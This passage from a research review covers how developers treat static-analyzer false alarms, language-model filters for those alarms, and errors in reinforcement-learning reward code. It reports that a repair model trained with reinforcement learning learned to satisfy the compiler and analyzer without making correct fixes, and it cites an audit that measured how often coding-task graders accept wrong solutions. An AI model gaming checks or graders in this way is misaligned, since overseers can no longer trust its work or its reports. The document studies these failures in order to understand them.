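| Other security engineers | everything else, in a full list | after the change has gone in | 21% |

The software security nonprofit OWASP (2019) hosts slides from a talk about Facebook's tools. The slides give a shorter version of the rule: high-confidence issues get an automatic comment, and medium-confidence issues go to the engineer on call or the product team.

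Zoncolan first reports a new category of error in the full list, which security engineers search and filter. They file a task with the responsible team if an alarm is real and with Zoncolan's developers if it is false. The developers then make the analysis more precise. Once the category is reliable enough, Zoncolan checks every code change for it. Sometimes a filter that drops very long chains of calls helps a category become reliable enough. About a third of the categories had reached this stage by 2019. Zoncolan's comments to the engineers who wrote the change explain how an attacker could exploit the error and refer to past incidents.

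Over six months, Facebook's engineers fixed 211 severe issues that Zoncolan had found during review and 122 that it had found in the full codebase, although far fewer categories were active during review. Across all severities, they fixed more issues from the full codebase. The team had promoted reliable categories to review, and the counts reflect how many errors each stage found rather than how willing engineers were to fix them, so the comparison is not a second test of the timing effect.

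Zoncolan accounted for 43.3 percent of the severe security bugs that Facebook detected, more than either manual security reviews or the bug bounty program. The team knew of about 11 errors that Zoncolan had missed. That number is low partly because it includes only errors that someone later found by other means, and only those in categories for which Zoncolan has rules.

### Why security staff accepted more false alarms

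The engineers write that they tolerate fewer missed errors as the possible damage rises, and that they accept more false alarms for security and privacy than elsewhere. Missing a use of a deprecated function does little harm, but an attacker may exploit a missed vulnerability for a long time without anyone noticing. If an error costs a thousand times as much as checking an alarm, it is worth reading a hundred false alarms to find one real error.

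Security engineers also tolerate false alarms more easily because looking for vulnerabilities is their job, so an alarm does not interrupt their work. Reading a codebase of this size by hand, their alternative, would take months or years. They choose which part of the list to search, and they complain about false alarms directly to people who can improve the tool.

Facebook does not publish the share of false alarms for any of the three groups of readers. The only related figure is that people acted on about 80 percent of Zoncolan's reports. Taken at face value, this means at most about 20 percent were false, which is no higher than the rate Infer's team believed its own tool had. Either the security engineers never needed their greater tolerance for false alarms, or the 80 percent leaves out alarms in the full list that nobody opened. The claim that they tolerate more false alarms is credible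 as a description of policy, but no numbers from Zoncolan support it.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool at Meta, Facebook's parent company, which uses language models to write tests that pass on the old code and fail on the changed code. Such a failure can reveal a bug or reflect a change the engineer intended. In the autumn of 2025, the team messaged 41 engineers to ask whether the new behavior was intended. Eight of the failures were bugs and 33 were false alarms, a false alarm rate of 80 percent. But four of the eight bugs would have caused serious failures in production, and the engineers said that dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes. Even at ten minutes each, the 33 false alarms would have taken five and a half hours in total.

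This result shows that a high share of false alarms can be acceptable when the bugs are severe and the alarms are quick to check. The tests targeted changes that a model had rated as risky, which helps explain why half of the bugs were serious. They ran overnight on the previous day's changes, so an alarm about new code can be useful even if it doesn't arrive within minutes. However, the trial was short and each engineer received only one question, so it is unclear whether they would have kept answering after five false alarms in a row. *Catching Bugs Before They Land* (Thummala, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method is now in production, with additional filtering to reduce the number of false alarms that engineers see.

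### Infer in 2026

Facebook's developers had resolved more than 100,000 of Infer's alarms by 2019. Infer 1.3.0, released in May 2026, removed the analysis behind the 2014 comparison in favor of a newer one called Pulse. The release still includes RacerD.

Pulse goes further than the original analysis in avoiding false alarms. The documentation of Infer illustrates this with a method that prints the address of a person's emergency contact:

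```java
void printContact(Person p) {
    System.out.println(p.getEmergencyContact().address);
}
```

The method fails if the person has no emergency contact. Pulse does not report this error at first, because it has no information about `p` and the error may not happen. It reports the error only when it finds a call that passes a value for which the method fails. Le, Raad and colleagues, who developed a research version named Pulse-X, call an error "latent" when it depends on the caller in this way and "manifest" when it does not. They report only manifest errors so that developers don't get too many alarms that may be false.

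In the robot reward example from the beginning, this rule would remove the false alarm about `target_speed`. It would also remove the true alarm about `distance_to_goal`, unless the analyzer could see a call that passes zero.

Pulse also limits the number of paths it follows. In a test O'Hearn describes, lowering the limit from 50 paths at a time to 20 made the analysis 2.75 times as fast, and it still found 97 percent of the issues.

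Infer 1.3.0 can also analyze Python, the language of most reward code, but in Python it mainly looks for code that starts a background operation and never waits for its result.

The review process that made Infer's alarms effective is also changing. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a rapidly growing number of code changes and a system that automates part of their review. In their explanations from 2014, the developers assumed that people would be discussing a change when the alarm appeared. If software approves a change, no reviewer will ask the author about an alarm, and the author may have moved on to other work before reading it.

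## Language models that sort alarms before people see them

At Airbus, Google and Facebook, people usually judged the alarms. Several companies and research groups have since added a language model to check alarms first. The model receives each alarm with the surrounding code and assesses whether the error can occur. Developers don't see the alarms it classifies as false.

Such a filter can also discard true alarms. In an invented example, an analyzer raises 100 alarms, 20 of them true, and a filter removes 90 percent of the false alarms and 10 percent of the true ones. That leaves 8 false alarms and 18 true ones, so the false-alarm share falls from 80 percent to 31 percent. At ten minutes per alarm, the filter saves about 12 hours of reading, but two of the 74 alarms it removes are true, and nobody knows which two.

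The calculation is easier with ratios. A filter multiplies the ratio of false to true alarms by the share of false alarms it keeps, divided by the share of true alarms it keeps:

80/20 × 0.1/0.9 = 4/9

Whether the filter is worth using depends on what people would do without it. A team that carefully reads all 100 alarms finds 20 errors, two more than with the filter, while a team that gives up after 30 finds about six. The studies below measure how well filters sort alarms, but they do not compare using a filter with having a team that stops reading early.

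### 433 alarms at Tencent

In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested filters on alarms from the advertising division of Tencent, a Chinese technology company. Tencent's own analyzer, BkCheck, scans every code change. Developers review each alarm, and a second person checks the ones they call false. The researchers treated these verdicts as correct for 433 alarms about null pointers, array bounds and division by zero. Of these, 328 (76 percent) were false and 105 were true.

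With a basic prompt, Claude Opus 4 removed only 26 percent of the false alarms, along with 17 percent of the true ones, which left the false-alarm share at 74 percent. LLM4PFA did much better by combining a model with static analysis. The analysis extracts the conditions under which the program can get from the source of a bad value to the line where that value causes harm. The model then judges whether those conditions can all be true at once.

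With four different models, LLM4PFA removed 94 to 98 percent of the false alarms but also 12 to 25 percent of the true ones, or about 13 to 26 real bugs. It lost the fewest real bugs with Claude Opus 4, where 17 percent of the remaining alarms were false, and the most with GPT-4o, where 7 percent were false. Checking each alarm cost between a quarter of a cent and 12 cents and took 13 to 58 seconds, compared with 10 to 20 minutes for Tencent's reviewers.

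Du and colleagues write that LLM4PFA keeps a high share of true alarms, but also that companies expect at least 90 percent, which it did not reach with any model. They suggest replacing one of the two rounds of human review with LLM4PFA. That would protect against lost bugs only if reviewers in the remaining round also checked the alarms it discarded.

The share of remaining alarms that are false also depends on the sample. The researchers excluded many false alarms because the code around them was incomplete or unavailable, and they estimate that over 90 percent of BkCheck's alarms are false in practice. If 90 percent were false and Claude Opus 4 made errors at the same rates, 38 percent of the remaining alarms would be false instead of 17 percent. Performance may also be worse on harder code. The alarms that every method misjudged were in functions about 96 lines longer than average, and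 most of BkCheck's alarms involve only short pieces of code.

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, can be misleading here. An older machine-learning classifier reached 76 percent accuracy on the Tencent data by calling every alarm false. Becker and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with Meta's filter for generated tests, which uses both language models and fixed rules. Over 98 percent of the test failures that the models scored lowest were false alarms, but so were almost all the failures overall. The filter cut human review by about 70 percent, and the team only "believes" that it lost no real bugs.

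### A model's verdict and an analyzer's proof

One run that triggers an error is enough to confirm an alarm. To discard an alarm safely, a filter has to rule out every such run. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, illustrate the difficulty with a real bug in an Android audio driver, shown here in simplified form:

```c
int items[16];
if (value > 16)          /* value: a 64-bit number from the user */
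    return -EINVAL;
int n = value;           /* n keeps only the lower 32 bits */
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    items[i] = ...;
```

The test does not always keep the loop inside the array. A user can supply −(2³² − 17), which is negative and passes the test. Its lower 32 bits equal 17, so the loop writes to `items[16]`, one place past the end. An earlier language-model filter and a manual review had both missed this bug.

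The researchers built a system, EVIDENT, in which the model writes a harness, a small C program that sets up the driver's data and calls the relevant function. Eva, a sound analyzer that works with ranges much as Astrée does, then checks whether the error can occur in the harness. EVIDENT discards the alarm only if Eva proves that the error cannot occur there.

A harness can also hide a bug. If the model limited `value` to between 0 and 16, as a sensible user would, Eva would correctly find no error in the harness, but the real driver would still have one. EVIDENT therefore requires the relevant inputs to cover the full range of their types. It also checks that the analysis reaches the reported line without skipping steps that the original detector listed.

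The researchers tested EVIDENT on 200 alarms from two detectors. Earlier papers and the researchers' further checks identified 40 of these as real bugs, so 80 percent were false alarms before filtering. The test compared EVIDENT with two filters that let the model decide: BugLens, an earlier system from some of the same researchers, and the coding agent Codex. All the results below are for GPT-5.5.

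| Filter | False alarms removed (of 160) | Real bugs discarded (of 40) | False-alarm share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 62% |
| Codex, told to avoid losing bugs | 123 | 11 | 56% |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 56% |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 59% |

The final false-alarm shares are nearly the same, so a team that watched only that measure could not tell that three of these filters had discarded more than a quarter of the real bugs. EVIDENT cost about $0.50 per alarm and took ten minutes, mostly for Eva's analysis, while Codex cost $1.20.

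The gain came from limiting what the model could decide. The system missed nine bugs when the researchers let GPT-5.5 choose the input ranges and switched off the checks. It missed four bugs and removed slightly fewer false alarms when they kept the full system but let the model overrule Eva.

With no losses among 40 bugs, the true loss rate could still be as high as about 7 percent. The researchers also developed their checks on harnesses for the same 200 alarms, though with a different model, so EVIDENT may do worse on new code. They state that the checks do not prove that a harness preserves every bug.

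Running a model several times can catch random slips, but the model may make the same error every time. Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) use repeated runs as a consistency check in *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*. The Tencent and Android studies both took the majority verdict of three runs, and their filters that let the model decide still discarded many real bugs.

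### The same filter on different code

A filter's error rates can change greatly from one set of alarms to another. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, gave alarms from the analyzer CodeQL to coding agents, which can search a codebase before reaching a verdict. On a sample from real Java projects, GPT-5 with the agent software OpenHands removed 28 of 30 false alarms but also discarded 12 of the 18 alarms that pointed to real vulnerabilities. The share of alarms that were false fell from 63 to 25 percent. DeepSeek Chat with the same software discarded no true alarms but removed only 39 percent of the false ones.

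Claude Sonnet 4 with another agent, SWE-agent, discarded 5 of 19 true alarms in the Java sample. On 50 alarms from recent C and C++ projects, which two people had labeled by hand, it discarded only 1 of 28 true alarms and removed 21 of 22 false ones, cutting the share of false alarms from 44 to 4 percent. But at least 12 of those false alarms were about supposedly unused variables, which an agent can refute by finding one use, so the result is weaker evidence about subtle errors.

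Without access to other files, the agent's share of correct verdicts on the C and C++ alarms fell from 96 to 44 percent, mostly because it could no longer reach a verdict. Recognizing the false alarm about `target_speed` in the robot reward also requires access to another file, because the range that makes the division safe is in a separate settings file.

Models can also rely too heavily on an analyzer. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked models to judge whether C and C++ functions were vulnerable and added notes from an analyzer, some deliberately false. False notes that a safety check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models usually looked for the check and found it. False notes that a check was present reduced detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. Having a model verify each note separately recovered 12 points for one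 model, but the gain for a second was about half as large and not statistically significant. A filter that receives an analyzer's assurances as background can therefore discard a true alarm if one of those assurances is wrong.

### What filtering does to a sound analyzer

If a sound analyzer raises no alarm about an operation, that operation is guaranteed to be safe. Anyone who reads only a filtered list of alarms loses this guarantee if the filter sometimes errs. An operation may be missing from the list because the analyzer proved it safe or because the filter discarded its alarm.

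Even a good filter greatly weakens the guarantee when a program has several errors. If a filter keeps each true alarm with probability 0.88, LLM4PFA's best rate at Tencent, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 0.88¹⁰, or 28 percent, chance of keeping all ten true alarms. The damage could be greater with Astrée, because one error can hide another from the analysis. If the filter discards the alarm about the first error, both stay hidden.

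The guarantee still holds if discarded alarms stay on record and someone reviews all of them before anyone relies on the proof. The filter then only decides which alarms people read first. Reviewing a sample takes less work but gives much weaker assurance. In the invented example, the filter discarded 74 alarms, two of them true. A reviewer who read 20 at random would have a 47 percent chance of finding at least one of the two.

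A filter can also keep the guarantee by discarding only alarms that it has proved false for the original program. EVIDENT comes close, but it proves alarms false only for the harness. Analyzers like Infer and Coverity's offer no such guarantee. A filter adds to the errors they already miss, as Coverity's own hidden suppression of false alarms did.

### Models that repair alarms or write the rules

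Some systems use a model to fix the code. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that classified 1,000 warnings from the analyzer SonarQube in 106 Java projects, then repaired the code or suppressed the warning. The agent accepted a change only if the project still built, the warning disappeared, no new warnings appeared and all tests passed. It found such a change for 96.8 percent of the warnings, but the rate of correct fixes was 86.3 percent, so passing every automatic check did not guarantee that a fix was right.

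ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, ran into the same gap while training a repair model with reinforcement learning. In *BitsAI-Fix*, Li, Long and colleagues (2025) describe a reward that at first gave 0.3 points if the repaired code compiled and another 0.7 if the original warning was gone. They found that the model tended to produce changes that satisfied the compiler and the analyzer "rather than truly correct fixes". They then added training examples in which the reward depended on similarity to fixes that developers had accepted. During the pilot, the share of fixes that senior engineers rated correct rose from 73.7 to 84.8 percent.

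Models can also write checkers, which then run as ordinary programs. *KNighter* (2025) presents a system that turns past repairs to the Linux kernel into new checkers. These checkers found 92 new bugs, which had been in the code for 4.3 years on average. Developers confirmed 77 of them and fixed 57. *TyPatch* (2026) restricts the model further, to writing rules for a fixed analyzer, so the model's errors can only affect those rules. People can inspect a rule once, and it gives the same alarms on every run, a consistency that Coverity's customers valued highly.

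Better rules can prevent false alarms. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) reports that refined rules removed 409 of 500 false alarms and kept 7 of 8 true ones. Eight true alarms are too few to show how often such refinements hide real bugs.

### Whether developers trusted the results

The Tencent, Android and CodeQL filter studies measured verdicts on labeled alarms, but not whether developers trusted the filtered list or kept using it. *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025) reports a small trial that measured trust, in which 12 professional developers triaged alarms from an ordinary analyzer and from one with a language model. With the language model, average time per alarm fell from 42 to 29 seconds, and trust rose from 2.7 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. The trust ratings are first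 impressions, which could change after a developer discovers that the filter has hidden a real bug.

Du and colleagues write that a model's explanations cut the time to check an alarm from about ten minutes to three, but they describe no experiment behind the figure. Faster checking is not necessarily better, because a plausible explanation can mislead a reviewer too. Anyone who read only the nearby lines in the audio driver could easily have believed that the test made the loop safe.

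The best evidence of continued use comes from ByteDance. Its team first counted clicks on an "Adopt" button, but most developers made the changes in their own editors, as Google's engineers had suspected their developers did. The team then counted a fix as adopted only if the code a developer submitted contained all of it. By this measure, developers adopted more than 12,000 fixes, and about 1,000 developers used at least one each week. This is evidence that many developers accept repairs they can inspect, but not of how they would react to a filter whose errors they cannot see.

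## What decided whether the analyzers were used

A language-model filter lowers the share of alarms that are false, but this helps only if false alarms kept people from using the analyzer. The deployments suggest two other explanations: when and where the alarms arrived, and whether the reader had a duty or an incentive to respond. The table includes Tencent's analyzer because developers there kept reading its alarms even though most were false.

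| Deployment | Guarantee sought | Who read the alarms | When | What counted as false | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrée, Airbus control software | no run-time errors | verification engineers | before certification | an error that investigation ruled out | zero | industrial use by 2015 |
| Coverity | none | customers' developers | periodic runs | an alarm that a user labeled false | aim below 20%, trouble above 30% | about 700 customers by 2009 |
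| FindBugs, Google | none | any engineer, later the change's author | nightly, later during review | an engineer's verdict | none | Google dropped it from review in 2011 |
| Tricorder, Google | none | author and reviewers | during review | a "Not useful" click | 10% | 146 analyzers by 2018 |
| Infer, nightly list | none | developers the team picked | after the code was in | the team's own estimate | 20% (estimate, not a limit) | almost no fixes |
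| Infer, review comments | none | author of the change | during review | no direct count, only fixes | none published | over 70% fixed |
| Zoncolan, Facebook | none | authors and security engineers | during review or later | no direct count, only actions taken | none published | found 43% of detected severe security bugs |
| BkCheck, Tencent | none | developers, then a second reader | every code change | an error that both readers ruled out | none | in use with at least 76% false |

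### Four ways to count

The percentages in this table are different quantities. Airbus investigated every alarm, Coverity counted users' labels, Google counted clicks and Facebook counted fixes.

An invented example shows how much the results of these methods can differ. An analyzer shows developers 100 alarms, 80 of them true. The developers fix 50, label 12 as false and ignore 38. They click on only 40 alarms, 38 to request or apply a fix and two to report "Not useful".

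| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus: investigate every alarm | 20 of 100 | 20% false |
| Coverity: count users' labels | 12 of 100 | 12% false |
| Google: count clicks | 2 of 40 | 5% not useful |
| Facebook: count fixes | 50 of 100 | 50% fixed |

Google's limit of 10 percent is therefore not necessarily stricter than Coverity's 20 percent.

The same problem appears in real data. *Case Study on Data-driven Deployment of Program Analysis* (Ljungberg, Åkerman and colleagues, 2021) describes MEAN, a system modeled on Tricorder that ran for eight weeks at a company with more than 3,000 employees. Developers marked 159 comments from Pylint, a checker for Python, as not useful and 177 as resolved. The closest equivalent to Google's formula gives 159/336, or 47 percent, far above the 25 percent at which Google could switch an analyzer off. But the 159 were only 1.4 percent of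 all Pylint comments, well below the MEAN team's 5 percent limit for that share. A few people can also dominate such figures. Two of the 52 users who clicked "Not useful" made about half of those clicks.

*Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, by Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues, explains the limits of fix rates, which may seem more objective than labels or clicks. It uses data from CodeGuru Reviewer, an analyzer that comments on code changes at Amazon. Fix rates favor alarms that are easy to fix. Removing a password from the code is simple, but replacing a weak encryption method may require changes to another team's system. Developers may also postpone fixing an error they accept as real, as happened at Facebook.

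Fix rates also don't measure what developers learn. One of Amazon's rules warns when Java code opens a stream of files and never closes it. The researchers followed 246 developers from their first alarm, which 142 of them (58 percent) fixed during the review. Later, 62 of the 246 changed the same kind of code again. Of these, 48 followed the rule without an alarm, four fixed the code after an alarm, and ten ignored the alarm. The second fix rate was 4 out of 14, or 29 percent, even though 52 of the 62 developers (84 percent) ended up with code that followed the rule. Developers who accept a rule stop triggering it, so those who reject it receive a growing share of the alarms.

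The data do not prove that developers learned from the alarms. Each record began with a change that broke the rule, and some developers would have done better the next time anyway. Luo and colleagues had no comparison group and did not intend their results to be statistically significant. But whatever caused the improvement, the fix rate did not reflect it.

### The share of false alarms

Apart from Coverity's rule of thumb, the best-known evidence on how many false alarms developers accept is a Microsoft survey reported in *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis* (Christakis and Bird, 2016). Of 2,000 randomly chosen developers invited, 375 answered. Ninety percent would tolerate a false alarm share of 5 percent, 47 percent would tolerate 15 percent, and only 24 percent would tolerate 20 percent. Christakis and Bird advise designers to aim for no more than 15 to 20 percent, though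 just over half of the respondents would find a tool at 15 percent unacceptable, and about three quarters would find one at 20 percent unacceptable.

These answers are about a hypothetical tool, and they depend on the question asked. When the survey asked about a trade-off, 49.3 percent preferred fewer false alarms even if the tool missed some real errors, and 50.7 percent preferred to find more real errors. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* cites the survey as showing that developers would accept missed errors in exchange for far fewer false alarms, but only about half of them said so.

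Developers also have complaints besides false alarms. For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 16 professionals at one large company and four graduate students in 2013. The participants described their experience, and most also worked through an analyzer's alarms while thinking aloud. Fourteen of the 20 complained about the output, including false alarms and the number of warnings. Nineteen had trouble understanding the results, 17 had problems with customization, and 15 said the tools fitted badly into their work. Some would have minded false alarms less if the output had been easier to sort through. The counts don't measure how serious each problem was. The Microsoft survey asked for a ranking, and false alarms came third, after unwanted default checks and badly worded messages.

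A low share of false alarms is not enough to get developers to use an analyzer, and it is not always necessary. Developers ignored Infer's nightly list of alarms, although Infer's team believed that few of them were false. Du and colleagues studied developers at Tencent who reviewed every alarm, even though most were false.

Security work provides more exceptions. Ami, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *False negative*, interviewed 20 practitioners about security analyzers, and nearly all would rather have many false alarms than miss a vulnerability. But people with similar false-alarm shares reached different verdicts:

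- A developer in financial technology was using a tool with about 80 percent false alarms, though disappointed by how few serious problems it found.
- Another practitioner, whose company had a tool with the same share, called it a waste of time.
- A developer of a Java server gave up on analyzers that had found no genuine problem at all, but would have read 100 false alarms if some real ones had seemed likely.

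For these participants, the value of finding real errors mattered at least as much as the share of false alarms. We cannot tell from the interviews how common such views are, because Ami and colleagues recruited half of the participants through their own professional networks and the other half from volunteers in an earlier survey.

O'Callahan (2017), in *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, argues that attitudes have changed. When he worked on analyzers as a graduate student, people assumed that nobody would use a tool with many false alarms. By 2017, he saw people in various projects reading through large numbers of them in case a few were real. He quotes a description of a very expensive tool that missed obvious bugs and raised alarms almost at random, but was still worthwhile if it caught bugs that people had missed. One reader thought he recognized this tool and called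 it "the bane of my existence", so people may keep using a tool they don't like. O'Callahan isn't sure what changed, but suggests that people may have come to value finding subtle bugs more. His examples show that tolerant users exist, but not that their number has grown. In 2008, Coverity's developers had already described security specialists who accepted 70 percent false alarms.

Published limits on false alarms are partly conventional. *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark for checkers written by AI agents, accepts a checker only if at most 25 percent of its alarms are false. The acceptance rate is 32.3 percent at that limit, and would be 32.1 percent at a limit of 10 percent and 32.8 percent at a limit of 50 percent. The exact limit hardly matters for ranking these checkers, but the benchmark does not test whether people would read the alarms.

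### Timing and place

Infer's fix rate jumped when its alarms moved into code review. This is the strongest evidence that how alarms are delivered affects whether developers act on them, but the age of the code changed at the same time, so delivery may not explain the whole jump.

The MEAN data help to separate the effect of when alarms arrive from the effect of reporting only on new code. The system commented on whole files during review, so developers saw alarms about new and old code at the same time. They fixed 28.9 percent of the alarms on lines they had just changed and 5.0 percent of those on other lines. Timing cannot explain this difference. Several developers said they could not act on comments about unchanged lines within the current change. Ljungberg and colleagues counted an alarm as fixed if it had disappeared by the final version, and new lines are more likely to change again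 for other reasons, so the true gap may be smaller. Even so, the result suggests that part of Infer's improvement came from reporting only on new code.

Programmers at Google lost confidence in FindBugs because of its false and unwanted alarms, even when the alarms appeared during code review. Developers who have chosen to monitor an analyzer don't need to see its alarms during review, as the periodic Coverity runs studied by Imtiaz and colleagues show. Facebook's developers, by contrast, had not asked for the nightly alarms.

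Most of the developers at Microsoft wanted to see alarms in their editor, and their next choice was the build output, ahead of code review. A quarter wanted the analyzer to run every time they compiled, and 24 percent wanted it to run after they finished a change but before they sent it for review. Many suggested two analyzers, a fast one in the editor and a slower one overnight. *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (2026), a review of industrial studies, found that developers rarely use analysis that runs separately from their local work, because it adds overhead. Tricorder and Infer also run on separate servers, but their comments appear where developers are already working.

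### The reader's duty or incentive

At Airbus, engineers had to resolve every alarm to complete the proof. The first run produced 467 alarms, which would probably have ended one of Coverity's sales trials, but Delmas and Souyris could accept them because a few adjustments removed nearly all of them. The requirement to resolve every alarm would not have been enough by itself to make the analyzer usable, since some later multithreaded Airbus programs left more alarms than engineers could realistically check by hand.

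Tencent's procedure makes alarms hard to ignore. A developer who calls an alarm false must write down the reason, and the second reader checks that decision. This account is based on interviews with only five people, but it explains how a tool with such a high share of false alarms can stay in use.

Team requirements also help explain why developers stop using analyzers. Only 9 percent of the developers in the Microsoft survey, or about 34 people, had used program analysis and then stopped. Of these, 24 percent stopped because their team no longer required it and 18 percent because they had moved to a team or company that did not use it. Another 21 percent could not find a suitable analyzer, often because of their programming language. False alarms were not among the three main reasons. Christakis and Bird conclude that team policy often decides whether developers use an analyzer.

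Requiring developers to process alarms may not make them care about the errors. One practitioner interviewed by Ami and colleagues described extreme pressure to get past the analyzer because the security team would otherwise withhold its approval. The same review of industrial studies reports that developers in specialized fields, such as embedded systems, see mandatory security tools as a poor fit for their work. Assigning alarms to particular developers is not enough either. Facebook's team did this with Infer's nightly alarms, but developers who ignored them apparently faced no consequences.

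The share of false alarms therefore matters more when users are free to ignore the tool. Coverity's potential customers and Google's programmers had that freedom, so a few bad alarms could do lasting damage. Engineers at Airbus and Tencent had to respond to alarms, so false ones mainly wasted their time. For voluntary users, a low share of false alarms and convenient delivery both seem necessary, since Infer's nightly runs lacked convenient delivery and FindBugs produced too large a share of false alarms during review. With so few cases, this explanation is plausible but untested.

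### Who wrote the record

Most accounts come from people who built, sold or chose to adopt the analyzers. They know details an outsider could not learn, but they also have reasons to present their decisions as sound. Even the evaluation of MEAN comes from the people who built it, some of them employees of the company where it ran. Imtiaz and colleagues provide an outside view, but only of projects that had used Coverity for at least five years.

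A company that gives up on an analyzer and never replaces it has little reason to publish, so failed tools are rarely written up. The public knows about Google's three attempts with FindBugs and Facebook's nightly list largely because both companies later succeeded and used the failures to explain why. In *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools*, Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold (2024) reviewed 89 papers, some of which describe a gradual decline. Upkeep becomes a burden and developers use the tool less and less until it serves no purpose, which is easy to miss because it happens slowly. The interviews have a similar bias, since everyone Johnson and colleagues spoke to had used static analysis.

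Research papers on new analyzers provide little evidence about whether developers would keep using them. In *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, a survey of 246 security analyzers, 182 papers show that a tool can find vulnerabilities but give no measure of its accuracy beyond a count of what it found.

None of these deployments varied the share of false alarms at random, so it is hard to separate the effect of that share from the effect of the kind of error reported. Tools with few false alarms often look for simple patterns, such as swapped arguments, which are also quick to understand and fix. Developers may like these tools because their alarms are easy to deal with, and a tool that reported subtle errors with equal accuracy might be less popular. A direct test would give similar teams the same analyzer at the same point in their work, let more false alarms through for a randomly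 chosen half of the teams, and compare how many alarms each group still read after several months.

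## How reward code and its authors differ from these settings

Most of these deployments involved large programs that teams maintained for years. A reward function may be a page long, and its author may rewrite it several times in a day. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, surveyed 24 expert practitioners of reinforcement learning, 92 percent of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), an audit of rewards for self-driving cars, found that all eight research teams that described their process had also used trial and error.

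### Thirty experts and a reward of four numbers

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, spend an hour on a small task. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. The reward is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

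The participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and 16 of the 30 submitted one that did not encode the task. In at least one layout of the grid, an agent that maximized such a reward would have done worse at avoiding hunger than one that maximized the true goal.

The main cause was that people ranked the states from best to worst and ignored how rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. With these rewards, the agent does best by standing at the water and drinking forever, even though the ranking looks sensible. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. An agent that goes back and forth eats for about ten steps before it gets thirsty (10 points), walks to the water hungry and thirsty (−9) and walks back hungry (2.7). It earns 3.7 points in 28 steps,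 or about 0.13 per step, while an agent that keeps drinking earns about 0.3 per step.

The participants had little time and no colleague to review their work, but real tasks are usually harder than this one. The 53 percent figure is therefore only a rough guide to error rates in practice.

### Error rates in published rewards and graders

The driving audit covered 19 papers and examined ten in detail. One of its checks compares the total reward for crashing halfway through a trip with the total for staying parked. The auditors could calculate both totals for nine rewards, and the crash had the higher total in seven of them. If a reward gives 100 points for a full trip, in proportion to distance, and subtracts 10 for a crash, crashing halfway scores 40 points and staying parked scores 0.

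A stricter check finds the success probability p at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Here G is the total reward for a trip. If the crash penalty in the example rises to 60, crashing halfway earns −10 and p is 10/110, or 9 percent. The reward would still favor driving even if the car crashed on nine trips out of ten. None of the nine published rewards required safer driving than the auditors' estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American, although one was for a racing game, where crashes matter less.

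Some designers may have kept the penalty low deliberately, because a car that is penalized heavily while it drives badly can learn not to move at all. The audit suggests raising the penalty as the driving improves. A researcher who had chosen a low penalty for this reason would still dismiss an alarm about it, and Google would count that alarm as an effective false positive.

Language models now write reward functions too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a model writes several reward functions, a program trains an agent with each, and the model revises the code after seeing the results. A typical search in this comparison used five rounds of eight functions each, or 40 training runs. Few of these model-written functions now fail to run. *An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model* reports that almost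 90 percent of 600 generated functions ran correctly, and almost all did when the model first analyzed the environment's code.

For graders, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports an attack on three sets of coding tasks, with one attempt per task to pass the tests without solving the problem. The following table puts these results together:

| Reward code | Sample | Kind of error | Share with the error |
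|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' rewards for the grid task | 30 | does not encode the task | 53% |
| Published driving rewards | 9 | crash scores above staying parked | 78% |
| Rewards written by a language model | 600 | does not run correctly | about 10% |
| Graders in SWE-bench Pro V2 | 100 | accepts a wrong solution | 23% |
| Graders in DeepSWE | 112 | accepts a wrong solution | 8% |
| Graders in Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 62 | accepts a wrong solution | 3% |

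The grader figures may be too low because a single attempt can miss a weakness. None of these studies measured how many *changes* to reward code introduce an error, and the share of a checker's warnings that are false depends directly on that number.

### The checkers that exist

A search of research papers, code repositories and package indexes found one released static checker for rewards, Audie Leon Sheridan's *goodhart* (2026). It applies 44 rules, 19 of them about the reward itself. A researcher using it describes the reward in a configuration file or an annotation, listing each source of reward, its size, and whether the agent receives it at every step or only at the end. For the boat race in CoastRunners, goodhart calculates that circling is worth 800 points and finishing 100, and raises an alarm.

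The tool works from a description, so it can find errors that are invisible in the code alone, but it raises false alarms when the description is incomplete. In another example, the reward is 1 for reaching a goal and −0.01 for each of up to 500 steps. An agent that never finds the goal loses 5 points by surviving all 500 steps and less by dying early, so goodhart warns that death beats survival. If the agent cannot die, the alarm is false. The documentation also lists errors that the tool cannot detect, such as missing reward terms and exploits of the simulator's physics.

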